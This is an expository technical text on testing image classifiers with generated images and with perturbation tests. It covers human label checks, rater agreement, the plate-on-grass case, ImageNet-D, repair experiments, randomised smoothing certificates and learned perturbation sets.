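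A prediction may also change because of the image generation process itself, rather than the intended alteration. When *VLTest* reconstructed its starting pictures without altering them, the model's output changed in 4 to 9 percent of cases. Testers should measure this rate first. Comparing predictions before and after an alteration also misses any mistake that appears in both, such as labeling a husky as a wolf each time.

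The other method compares two classifiers on the same image and counts a test when

f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x).

This needs no starting image, so it also works on fresh samples, and it does not matter whether the image kept the requested label. If the image shows exactly one class, at least one classifier is wrong. It follows that the share of disagreements, d, cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

d ≤ e₁ + e₂.

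LATTE's two house-number classifiers disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 generated images. If every image showed one clear digit, at least one classifier had an error rate of about 25 percent or more. On held-out photographs, each errs on about 4 percent. Either the generated images are much harder to classify than the photographs, or many of them don't show one clear digit, and nobody checked which.

Disagreement between two classifiers does not show which one is wrong, and it misses cases where both make the same mistake. On ImageNet, both can be right, because many photographs show objects from more than one class. The number of changed or conflicting answers does not measure the number of errors, but both methods are useful for choosing which images people should look at first.

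### Checking by hand

For images generated without steering, raters should look at every apparent failure and at a random sample of the images the classifier seemed to get right. The sample shows how often the generator follows the request overall. Mixing the two groups also keeps raters from guessing that every picture is a suspected failure.

Raters should not be told which class was requested or which class the classifier chose. For ten digits, the form can list all ten and "not a digit". For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella offered the expected class, the predicted class, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Adding "both classes" would cover images that show both. An "unsure" option, which Weissl and colleagues offered, avoids forcing raters to guess.

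Some labels take expertise to check. In Ghobari and colleagues' study, two labellers with about three hours of training could judge whether added snow looked wrong, but the company's own experts had to check whether a cracked insulator still appeared cracked. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because many ImageNet classes are closely related breeds that take expertise to tell apart. Their reviewers could also look at other photographs of the class and search the web. They confirmed that one yellow car was a taxi by recognising a bridge behind it and looking up that city's taxis.

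**Number of raters.** Suppose each rater gives the wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is then wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

of the time, and the majority of five 0.9 percent. The tester can get the three-person result more cheaply by asking two people and calling in a third only when they disagree, as *VLTest* does. Two such raters disagree on 18 percent of images, so each image takes 2.18 ratings on average instead of 3. At the 9 cents per rating that HyNeA's developers paid, checking all 474 apparent failures would cost about $93. Real raters are not independent, because they tend to stumble over the same ambiguous pictures, so the true error rates will be higher.

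Riccio and Tonella put one easily recognized image in each survey as an attention check and threw out the answers of anyone who got it wrong. Someone who clicks at random among 11 options has a 9 percent chance of passing one such check and a less than 1 percent chance of passing two.

Discarding disputed images makes the result look more certain than it is. The two raters disagreed on 10 of SINVAD's 20 pizza images and accepted 6 of the other 10, which gives the reported 60 percent validity. Of all 20 images, anywhere from 30 percent (if none of the disputed images is valid) to 80 percent (if all are) could be valid. A tester can report that range, ask a third rater, or have the raters discuss the disputed images. In Vasudevan and colleagues' panel, discussion sometimes changed the outcome because one reviewer had noticed something the other four had missed.

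**Agreement.** The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when most images are valid, because raters would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), an automatic check and a human majority agreed on 64.1 percent of one set of items, but kappa was only 0.124, which means that chance alone would have produced about 59 percent.

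The same paper also reports agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts, which is often more informative than overall agreement. If two judges both reject d images, the first alone rejects b others, and the second alone rejects c others, their agreement on rejections is 2d / (2d + b + c). SelfOracle and the human assessors both rejected 29 images and disagreed on 66 + 107, so their agreement on rejections was 58/231, or 25 percent, while their overall agreement was 81 percent.

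Whether one labeller is consistently stricter also matters. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), two people disagreed about 46 generated images, and the same person was stricter in 44 of those cases. Random slips would have split roughly evenly, so the two must have been applying different rules, and the remedy is a clearer instruction rather than more raters. The researchers also had one labeller repeat 100 images after a day and another 100 after three and a half days to check whether a person applies their own rule consistently.

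The tester can then use the raters' verdicts to correct the failure rate. In the example with 10,000 images, careful raters would confirm 294 of the 474 apparent failures, and the sample of passing images would help the tester estimate that about 9,800 images show the requested class. The corrected rate is 294/9,800, or 3 percent.

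## Finding out whether the failure also happens on real photographs

A tester generates a picture of a plate lying on grass, raters confirm that it shows a plate, and the classifier calls it something else. The answer is wrong, but it could have any of three causes:

- **The grass.** If the classifier relies on the background, it will probably also fail on photographs of plates on grass.
- **Something that changed along with the grass.** The generator may draw plates on grass from a different angle, or without food. If the classifier is reacting to that, it will fail on some photographs, but not on the ones the tester expects.
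- **Traces of the generator.** The image may contain fine patterns that no camera produces. In that case the classifier may recognise every real plate on grass.

Collecting more photographs of plates on grass would help only if the grass causes the failure. The tester can partly separate the possible causes by generating more images. Images of plates on a table made with the same generator contain similar traces of it, so if the classifier recognises those plates, the traces alone probably don't explain the failure. The tester can also vary the food while keeping the grass. But a generator might draw grass less convincingly than a tablecloth, and only photographs are free of its traces.

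### Plates with and without food

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier recognised only 2 percent of the plates.

Plates in ImageNet usually hold food, but almost all the plates Stable Diffusion generated were empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a generator they had adapted to produce plates like ImageNet's.

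| Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion, plate in the grass | 2% |
| Adapted generator, plate | 90% |
| Adapted generator, plate in the grass | 75% |
| Adapted generator, empty plate | 6% |

Grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the food lowered it by 84. To confirm without a generator that the missing food was the cause, the researchers photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass. If grass causes the failures, the classifier should fail on both plates on grass, whereas if missing food causes them, it should fail on both empty plates. The researchers present the classifier's answers as confirmation that the missing food was the cause. The photographs support this explanation, but the researchers report no accuracy for them, so we can't tell how often the classifier fails on real empty plates.

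The 2 percent result came from a real fault but suggested the wrong explanation for it. Adding photographs of picnics to the training set would not have fixed the fault. Testing the classifier on ordinary Stable Diffusion's images of plates without grass would probably have given a warning, since those plates were empty too.

Photographs from a search engine can mislead in the same way. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates in the results were empty. A tester who checks a suspected fault by searching for photographs, as Wiles and colleagues did for their flies and crayfish, has to check them for such differences too.

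Large effects can be confirmed with few photographs. If a classifier recognised 90 percent of real empty plates, the chance of it failing on eight or more out of ten would be less than one in a million, so that many failures would be enough to rule out the 90 percent rate. The ten photographs should show different plates, because something else about a single plate may cause it to be misclassified every time. Grass has a smaller effect, a drop from 90 to 75 percent, and the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it would take about 97 photographs with grass and 97 without.

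### Learning a word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues adapted the generator with an existing method called textual inversion. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before generating an image. Textual inversion adds an invented word, S, and searches for the list v that makes the model generate a particular set of images when S appears in the prompt.

For the class "plate", the program takes ImageNet's training photographs of plates, adds random noise ε to them, and asks the model to estimate that noise, given the prompt "a photo of a S". It then adjusts v to reduce the average of

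‖ε − ε_model(noisy image, v)‖²,

which is the error that diffusion models minimise in their original training. Only v changes. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it still knows what grass looks like, and the tester can ask for "a photo of a S in the grass". The researchers ran 3,000 such adjustments for each class and published the 1,000 resulting words under the name ImageNet*.

A learned word can specify things that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as the particular kind of wolf in ImageNet. It should also avoid the ambiguity of names like "crane", because the program learns the word from pictures of the right kind of crane.

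The program then filters the images with two CLIP scores, one for the object and one for the requested condition. It sets the object threshold at a score that 80 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs of that class exceed. This threshold would therefore reject one in five of those real photographs, presumably the less typical ones.

In a survey, online workers picked out the images that showed a given object or condition. For each of the five conditions, they selected the generated ImageNet* images more often than images from Bing. Photographs retrieved from LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, showed the requested condition about as often as the ImageNet* images did, but more often lacked the object. Filtering the generated images increased how often they showed the object and how often they showed the condition.

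A disadvantage of the method for testers is that a learned word includes whatever usually accompanies the object, so the word for "plate" means something like "plate with food on it". This is useful for measuring the effect of grass, because the food stays. But it hides the more serious fault, since the classifier recognised 90 percent of the adapted generator's ordinary plates. Unadapted Stable Diffusion revealed that fault because its plates look different from those in ImageNet. A tester can use the unadapted generator to look for faults and the adapted one to find out what causes them.

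Vendrow and co-workers also compared many ImageNet classifiers under 23 conditions. Putting objects "in the water" lowered average accuracy about as much as putting them under "studio lighting". Classifiers that did better on ordinary generated images also did clearly better in water, but their advantage under studio lighting was smaller. If photographs show the same pattern, a developer can expect general improvements to a classifier to help more with water than with lighting.

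### Traces that networks can see

Recent generators still leave traces in their pictures, even when people take the pictures for photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, to generate new pictures from the captions. A network trained to tell the generated pictures from the photographs was right almost every time, although both sets showed much the same scenes.

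Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on photographs, then repeated this with altered versions of the images to find where such differences lie. One version was a depth map, which keeps shapes but removes colour and texture. They also used a classifier that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it had to rely on texture. As training data, generated images came closer to matching real ones when only shape was available, and fell further behind when only texture was. The gap was also larger when the images kept only fine detail than when they kept only the smooth parts.

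The next table gives results for classifiers trained on unaltered images. The generated ones came from prompts containing only the class name.

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
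| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on pictures from Qwen-Image recognised nearly all new pictures from that model but only a tenth of the photographs. This suggests that the pictures within each class are very alike, which fits the low diversity the researchers measured directly. *Fast and Useful* (2026) shows that a large gap remains with a newer model, FLUX.2-klein. On 100 ImageNet classes, a classifier trained only on FLUX.2-klein images reached 17.1 percent accuracy on photographs, compared with 77.1 percent for one trained on photographs.

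Adapting the generator to the dataset first may help. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned diffusion models on the groups of images in a dataset. Classifiers trained only on the generated images did surprisingly well on the test set, even on the group they classified least accurately.

These studies suggest that unnatural texture in generated images might cause failures that would not happen on photographs, and that a narrow range of generated images might hide failures that would happen. But the studies don't measure either risk for a tester, because they train classifiers on generated images and test them on photographs, whereas a tester usually has a classifier trained on photographs and tests it on generated images. Training data also has to represent a whole class, while a tester needs only one valid image to show that a classifier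 makes a mistake.

The available evidence suggests that traces alone seldom cause errors when a classifier trained on photographs is tested on generated images. Such classifiers did relatively well on the pictures in Adamkiewicz's study. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs recognised up to 96.86 percent of newly generated pictures of the same ten classes, though pictures of 32 by 32 pixels retain little fine texture. Traces could still cause errors on images that are already hard to classify, including those that a search has moved close to a classifier's decision boundary. To find out, researchers would have to compare a classifier's failures on generated images with its failures on matching photographs, which Adamkiewicz and his co-workers did not do.

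Dunn and colleagues argue that a test image doesn't have to be realistic as long as people can recognise the class. They reason that if a classifier correctly identifies an unrealistic palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear in the sky, something is wrong with its internal "logic". This answers the objection about traces well, because both pictures look equally artificial and only one causes the mistake.

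But this argument holds only if the clouds are the only relevant change. Their search can alter several features at once, and the added clouds may contain artifacts. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that clouds influence the classifier, not how often the classifier will misjudge photographs of palaces on cloudy days. Dunn and his co-workers add that anyone who wants a classifier to see as people do should also care about unrealistic pictures. That matters less for a classifier that will only receive photographs.

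### Images chosen because several models fail on them

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object, combining each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The odd combinations did not make the images difficult to classify, as a large version of CLIP recognised 94 to 96 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of ImageNet photographs.

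To get a harder test, the researchers kept only the images that four models all got wrong. Three were versions of CLIP and the fourth was a ResNet-50. People then removed images that didn't show the intended object clearly, which left 4,835. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ImageNet photographs that the same four models got wrong.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | Photographs chosen the same way |
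|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | – |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% | – |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 version | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

None of the models in the table were used in the selection. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models that answer questions in words, so the researchers gave them only two labels to choose from, the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP scored highest. Guessing would score 50 percent, so LLaVA's 49.7 percent on ImageNet-D is no better than chance, even though it looks much higher than ResNet-101's score.

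The last column supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that generated images can match photographs in finding failures that several models share. It also shows how much of the drop comes from the selection, because photographs without deliberately unusual backgrounds were even harder than ImageNet-D once the researchers had chosen them in the same way. Wrong labels may account for part of this, since photographs that every model gets "wrong" tend to include many mislabelled ones.

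A model can score low on the benchmark and still fail on few of the generated images overall. Suppose the four models used to select images all fail on the same 100 out of 10,000. If a fifth model recognises 22 of those 100 and 95 percent of the other 9,900, it scores 22 percent on the selected images and 94 percent on the full set (9,427 of 10,000).

The selection also makes it harder to identify a cause. Without the successes, a tester cannot tell whether a large number of failures in front of a swimming pool means that pools are difficult or only that the generator drew many pools. If some trace of the generator makes all four models misclassify an image, the selection keeps that image, and the human check cannot remove it when the trace is invisible to people.

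Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that this kind of selection also distorts comparisons between models. They examined ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among the most accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. This sudden change occurs at the ResNet-50's accuracy, so it reflects the choice of that model as well as the difficulty of the photographs. Failures that four models share are useful examples to investigate, but a tester who wants to compare models needs images selected without using any of them.

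### Whether artificial tests predict results on photographs

Researchers can check whether classifiers that do well on artificial tests also do well on new photographs, instead of examining faults one at a time. The answer depends on how they account for each classifier's overall accuracy, because a more accurate classifier tends to do better on almost any test.

Taori and colleagues dealt with this by measuring what they call effective robustness:

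ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images, and β gives the accuracy on the new images expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 76 percent on ImageNet usually score 64 percent on a new set of photographs. A classifier that scores 76 percent on ImageNet and 67 percent on the new set then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

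The researchers tested 204 ImageNet models. For those with special training or extra data, they compared robustness to edited photographs with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 for worst-case pixel edits. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in effective robustness on the new photographs. Of the methods they examined, only training on larger and more varied data helped with several kinds of new photograph, and it did not help every model.

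There were some exceptions. Models trained to resist pixel edits gave more consistent answers across neighbouring video frames than expected from their ordinary accuracy, though on average they got fewer frames right than comparable models without that training. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, also predicted results on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions did.

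Taori et al. call their artificial tests "synthetic", but all of them were edited photographs. Their finding is therefore evidence against relying on perturbation tests to predict performance on new photographs, but it doesn't show whether generated tests predict it better. Zhang et al. found that four training methods designed to help with corruptions or texture lowered the error on ImageNet-C without raising accuracy on ImageNet-D. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things, but this doesn't show which is closer to real photographs.

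To measure how well tests on generated pictures agree with tests on photographs, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network architectures on generated pictures of the cats and bears, then tested each network on new generated pictures and on photographs. For each generator, networks that made more errors on one test tended to make more on the other. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where the error rate on generated pictures accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the error rate on photographs (r² = 0.92).

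This result is more encouraging for ranking networks than for investigating a particular fault. The 90 networks differed in overall quality, and the better ones would probably have scored higher on both tests even if the generated pictures were no help in finding specific weaknesses. Calculating effective robustness would separate the effect of overall quality from that of specific weaknesses. The networks were also trained on generated pictures, so the result may not hold for classifiers trained on photographs.

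The same researchers built an extreme counterexample by training a network on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was 0.5 percent on generated pictures and 99.25 percent on photographs. They point out that ordinary training would almost never produce such a network. But it proves that a good score on generated images cannot by itself guarantee anything about photographs, however many images the tester generates.

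### Repairing the classifier as a check

A tester who suspects a fault, such as the one with the empty plates, can try to repair it and see whether the classifier improves on photographs.

1. The tester groups the failing images and describes the suspected fault, in this case that the classifier needs to see food.
2. A generator makes new training images that address the fault, such as empty plates labelled "plate".
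3. The tester retrains one copy of the classifier with these images and another with the same number of ordinary generated plates.
4. The tester compares the two copies on photographs that played no part in the earlier steps.

If the first copy does clearly better than the second on real empty plates, the description of the fault was probably right. The second copy serves as a control because any extra training may help a little. The test uses real photographs because a classifier can learn to cope with a generator's style without learning anything about real plates.

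Results from Zhang and his co-workers show how large that difference can be. They retrained a ResNet-18 with generated images that their four models had recognised, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose by 19.3 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, it rose by only 4.6 points. A copy retrained with additional ImageNet photographs instead of the generated images gained 3.3 points on ObjectNet, only 1.3 points less. *CNS-Bench* also reports better results on altered real scenes after training on a mixture of generated and real images.

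Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, tested a more specific repair. They started from failures on real photographs, so their test of the description and the repair avoids the uncertainty of generated failures. They ran each classifier on 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs, collected its mistakes and split them in half. ChatGPT listed unusual backgrounds for each class, such as a jungle for a wallet, and CLIP chose the one that best matched each failure in the first half. Stable Diffusion then generated images of the class against the backgrounds CLIP had chosen most often.

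The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, giving the generated images half the weight of the original ones. They also retrained copies with images from prompts that contained only the class name. For a ResNet-50, the results were

| Measured on | Before | Images with the chosen backgrounds | Images from class names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unused half of the failures | 0% | 27.2% | 10.7% |
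| 20,000 other photographs | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

Chegini and Feizi conclude that wrong associations with backgrounds cause more than a fifth of the errors. The 16.5-point advantage over class names suggests that the backgrounds mattered. But the classifier initially got all the failures wrong, so its score on them could not fall.

The second row shows that the repair also caused new errors. The original ResNet-50 got 23.7 percent of the 20,000 photographs wrong. If the repair also fixed 27.2 percent of those errors and caused no new ones, accuracy should have risen by 6.4 points. It rose by 0.4, so the retrained classifier must have made new errors on about 6 percent of the photographs, nearly as many as it fixed. The repair's advantage over class names on these photographs was 0.14 points, or 28 images.

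The descriptions may also be partly wrong, because CLIP had to choose from a list of unusual backgrounds and so assigned one even to a photograph with an ordinary background. A failed repair wouldn't prove a description wrong, since the generated images could be too poor to improve the classifier.

Chegini and Feizi could have tested their explanation more directly by collecting photographs with the suspected backgrounds, including ones the classifier already got right. A tester would photograph full and empty plates and score both retrained copies on all the photographs. If the repair worked as intended, the copy trained on empty plates should recognise many more of the real empty plates than the other copy, and about as many of the full ones.

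## Deciding between generated tests, perturbation tests and a mixture

Generated tests can expose a classifier that recognises a plate only when there is food in the image. But the tester has to find a suitable generator, pay people to check labels, and then collect photographs that confirm the fault. Perturbation tests take much less work, and for small pixel edits a tester can sometimes prove that no such edit to a given photograph will make the classifier fail.

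### What small edits do well

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every colour value has moved by up to 4/255, so a tester can run many such edits without having anyone check the labels. About 80 percent of the tests generated by Dunn and colleagues keep their label. They point out that stricter limits on the changes would raise this share, but each test would then take more computing.

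Pixel edits are also quick to make. An attack runs the classifier perhaps a few hundred times and needs no generator, so it usually takes seconds. In the benchmark by Maryam and her co-workers, a diffusion model took about 26 minutes to produce each usable CIFAR-10 test.

Perturbation tests are easy to reproduce, because applying the same blur to the same photographs gives the same test images in any laboratory. A developer can rerun the tests after every change to the classifier without any human work. Testers can reuse saved generated images too, but a fresh set depends on the generator's version, its settings and the wording of the prompt. When a classifier fails on a perturbed photograph, the cause is also known, because the photograph differs from the original only by the perturbation p, whereas a generator may change several features at once.

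Crafted pixel patterns matter most where somebody can alter the image file, for example before uploading it to a content filter. An attacker picks the image most likely to fool the classifier, so a low failure rate on typical pictures is little protection. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such patterns take little computation to produce but rarely arise by chance. They are therefore a smaller concern for a camera that sends its pictures straight to the classifier.

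An attack that finds nothing may have been too weak. Brau and colleagues describe defences that seemed to work until researchers improved the attacks. A proof removes this doubt, but exact proofs for ordinary networks are hard to compute. The general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Researchers have therefore changed the classifier to make proofs easier.

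### A certificate from a vote

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier h that decides by vote. A program makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs f on them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, h gives the same answer for every edit p with

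‖p‖₂ ≤ R, where R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the theorem to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose f changes its answer at a flat boundary at distance d from x. A noisy copy of x stays on the original side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem is that no other shape of boundary with the same p_A would let a smaller edit change the vote.

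The program has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower limit. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the answer "dog". With 99.9 percent confidence, p_A is at least 0.9865, so

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9865) ≈ 0.5 × 2.21 ≈ 1.11.

If all 10,000 copies agreed, the lower limit would be 0.9993 and the radius 1.60. With this many copies, the program cannot certify a radius above about 3.2σ.

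A radius of 1.11 is small. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows changing one pixel from dark grey to light grey, or shifting every colour value by about 0.7 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy copies, so many current methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that this step leaves errors that make the images differ from the classifier's training images. They retrained the classifier on especially harmful examples of these errors. The table gives its certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of photographs that it classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

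| ℓ₂ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same smoothed classifier without edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 68% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

These figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 64 percent is about 54 to 73. The last column drops because radii of 2.0 and above need more noise, with σ at 1.0 instead of 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this conflict by choosing a noise level for each image. A further vote certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images and adds about 60 percent to the computation.

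Certification is also slow. Park and colleagues calculate that, at 2019 speeds, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with up to 100,000 copies each would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues needed 52 minutes to certify one photograph with an earlier diffusion-based method. Their own model handles noise and classification in a single pass, which reduces computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based methods. Park and colleagues instead train a network to predict the outcome of the vote, which saves computation overall after about 100,000 images.

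Other certificates need no vote. If a network's scores can never move more than L times as far as the image does, an edit has to be large enough to close the gap between the two highest scores. Brau and colleagues give the certified ℓ₂ radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 1.4/1.41 ≈ 0.99. The developer has to build the limit L into every layer, which has so far reduced accuracy a lot. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 22.4 percent of ImageNet photographs at radius 1. Its network has two billion parameters and classified 41.0 percent of the unedited photographs correctly.

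Either certificate proves only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that mistakes a husky on snow for a wolf will make the same mistake throughout the certified region. A smoothing certificate also applies only to the voting classifier h, so a developer who certifies h and then releases f has no guarantee for f.

### Faults that generated tests tend to miss

Sensor noise, for example, is usually missing from diffusion models' images because the models learn to remove noise. A tester can ask for a grainy photograph, but the prompt does not set the amount of grain or match it to a particular camera.

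A generator trained on compressed photographs may reproduce faint traces of compression, but the tester cannot ask it for a given quality setting. A perturbation formula can apply that setting exactly, and the effect differs between models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how far such changes shift the internal representations of ImageNet photographs in CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used models of the same size. JPEG compression shifted CLIP's representations about twice as far as DINOv2's (0.084 against 0.038), while defocus blur shifted DINOv2's further (0.146 against 0.108). A tester who tries only one kind of perturbation could therefore pick the wrong model, although these figures do not measure how many answers changed.

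Generated tests also miss most crafted pixel patterns, because a generator that makes natural-looking pictures has no reason to produce them.

Generated tests tend to miss anything absent from the generator's training data, such as infrared pictures. A tester who has one real infrared photograph can start perturbation tests by editing it.

The faults that small pixel edits miss, such as reliance on the background, are largely the ones that generators can reveal.

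| | Perturbation tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reached | Sensitivity to noise, blur, compression, small shifts and crafted pixel patterns | Reliance on background, pose, weather, colour or anything else the generator can vary |
| Certainty of the label | Nearly certain for small edits, less so for severe corruptions | Varies widely with the generator and the search |
| Cost per test | One classifier run for a corruption, up to several hundred for an attack | From a fraction of a second for a sampled picture to several minutes for a steered one |
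| Human work | Little or none | Checking apparent failures and a sample of the passes |
| What a failure proves | A known edit of a known photograph causes a wrong answer | If the label is right, the classifier gets this picture wrong. Only photographs can show that the fault affects them too |
| What passing proves | After an attack, only that this attack found nothing. With a certificate, that no edit within the radius changes the answer | After random sampling, that failures are probably rare on this generator's pictures. After a search, only that this search found nothing |

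The simplest mixture is to generate a picture and then corrupt it. A tester who suspects that a classifier confuses wolves with huskies on snow can generate both animals on snow, add camera noise by formula and check whether the classifier confuses them more often. This combines scenes the tester has no photographs of with damage the generator cannot produce on request.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

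Some changes are hard to write as a formula but easy to photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, each showing the same scene before and after a change. Their generator g takes an image x and a latent vector z, and returns an altered version of x. The permitted changes form the set

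S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

This looks like an ordinary perturbation test, except that the bound applies to the latent vector z. A tester can search the set for errors, a developer can train on those errors, and randomised smoothing can add noise to z instead of the pixels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 12 corruptions at their highest severity, including fog, snow, blur and compression. Half of the corrupted images had latent codes of length 3.9 or less, and three quarters had codes of length 10.2 or less. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers. The last two columns show accuracy when a search picks the most harmful change within each radius.

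| Training | Unaltered photographs | Corrupted photographs | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against small ℓ₂ pixel edits | 90.8% | 74.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Against worst-case learned changes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last row has the best worst-case figures, as expected, because the same generator made the training images and the tests. The corruption tests are better evidence. On those, the classifier trained on learned changes beat the one trained on corrupted photographs by 2.6 points. On three kinds of corruption that neither classifier had trained on, it led by 4.9 points (89.9 percent against 85.0).

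With smoothing in the latent space, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4 percent of images at a radius of 3.9. They say this radius largely covers JPEG compression and blur from poor focus. They certified none at 10.2, but with their settings that radius required all 10,000 votes to agree.

They also learned changes of lighting from a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. Accuracy over the whole learned set was 27.1 percent after training on the photographs directly and 35.4 percent after training against the worst learned lighting. A separate smoothed model certified 12.4 percent of pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes.

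### What a learned certificate depends on

The vote can give the wrong result by chance, though Wong and Kolter limit the probability of this to 0.1 percent per image. The other conditions are harder to check.

The learned set has to contain the real changes. Wong and Kolter report that the generator's closest reproduction of a corrupted CIFAR-10 photograph has an average error of 0.005. If this is the mean squared difference per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ₂ distance to the real corrupted photograph is about √(3,072 × 0.005) ≈ 3.9. If they first divided the colour values by their standard deviation, as is common, the distance is about 1. Both distances exceed 0.5, the usual bound for CIFAR-10 pixel attacks, so a certificate for the generator's closest reproduction doesn't cover the real corrupted photograph.

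Every picture within the radius also has to keep its label. At the full radius, some of the learned lighting cast shadows dark enough to obscure the objects.

Voting creates another difficulty when a generator makes the changes. With an edit p and pixel noise δ, (x + p) + δ equals x + (p + δ), so the program can run the vote on an edited image without knowing the edit. Generators don't follow this rule, and the certificate for x concerns votes over the pictures g(z₀ + z, x), where z₀ is the change and z is the noise. But a program in use receives only the altered picture x′ = g(z₀, x), so it has to vote over g(z, x′). The guarantee carries over only if both votes have the same winner, and the generator's training doesn't ensure that.

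*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two methods, ApproxLine and GCERT, that certify robustness to changes in a generator's latent space, and criticizes their need for enough training images of the relevant change. It proposes using a description of the change in words to define a direction in the model's internal representation, then certifying how far an image's representation can move in that direction before the model's answer changes. This method needs no generator, but its certificate depends on whether the direction matches what the change does to real photographs.

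*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses latent smoothing to compare an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck, a network that predicts named features and then uses them to predict the class. On pictures of 200 kinds of bird, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii. On an easier ten-class dataset, the certificates could not distinguish the two models, because both kept 100 percent accuracy at every noise level and had nearly identical radii.

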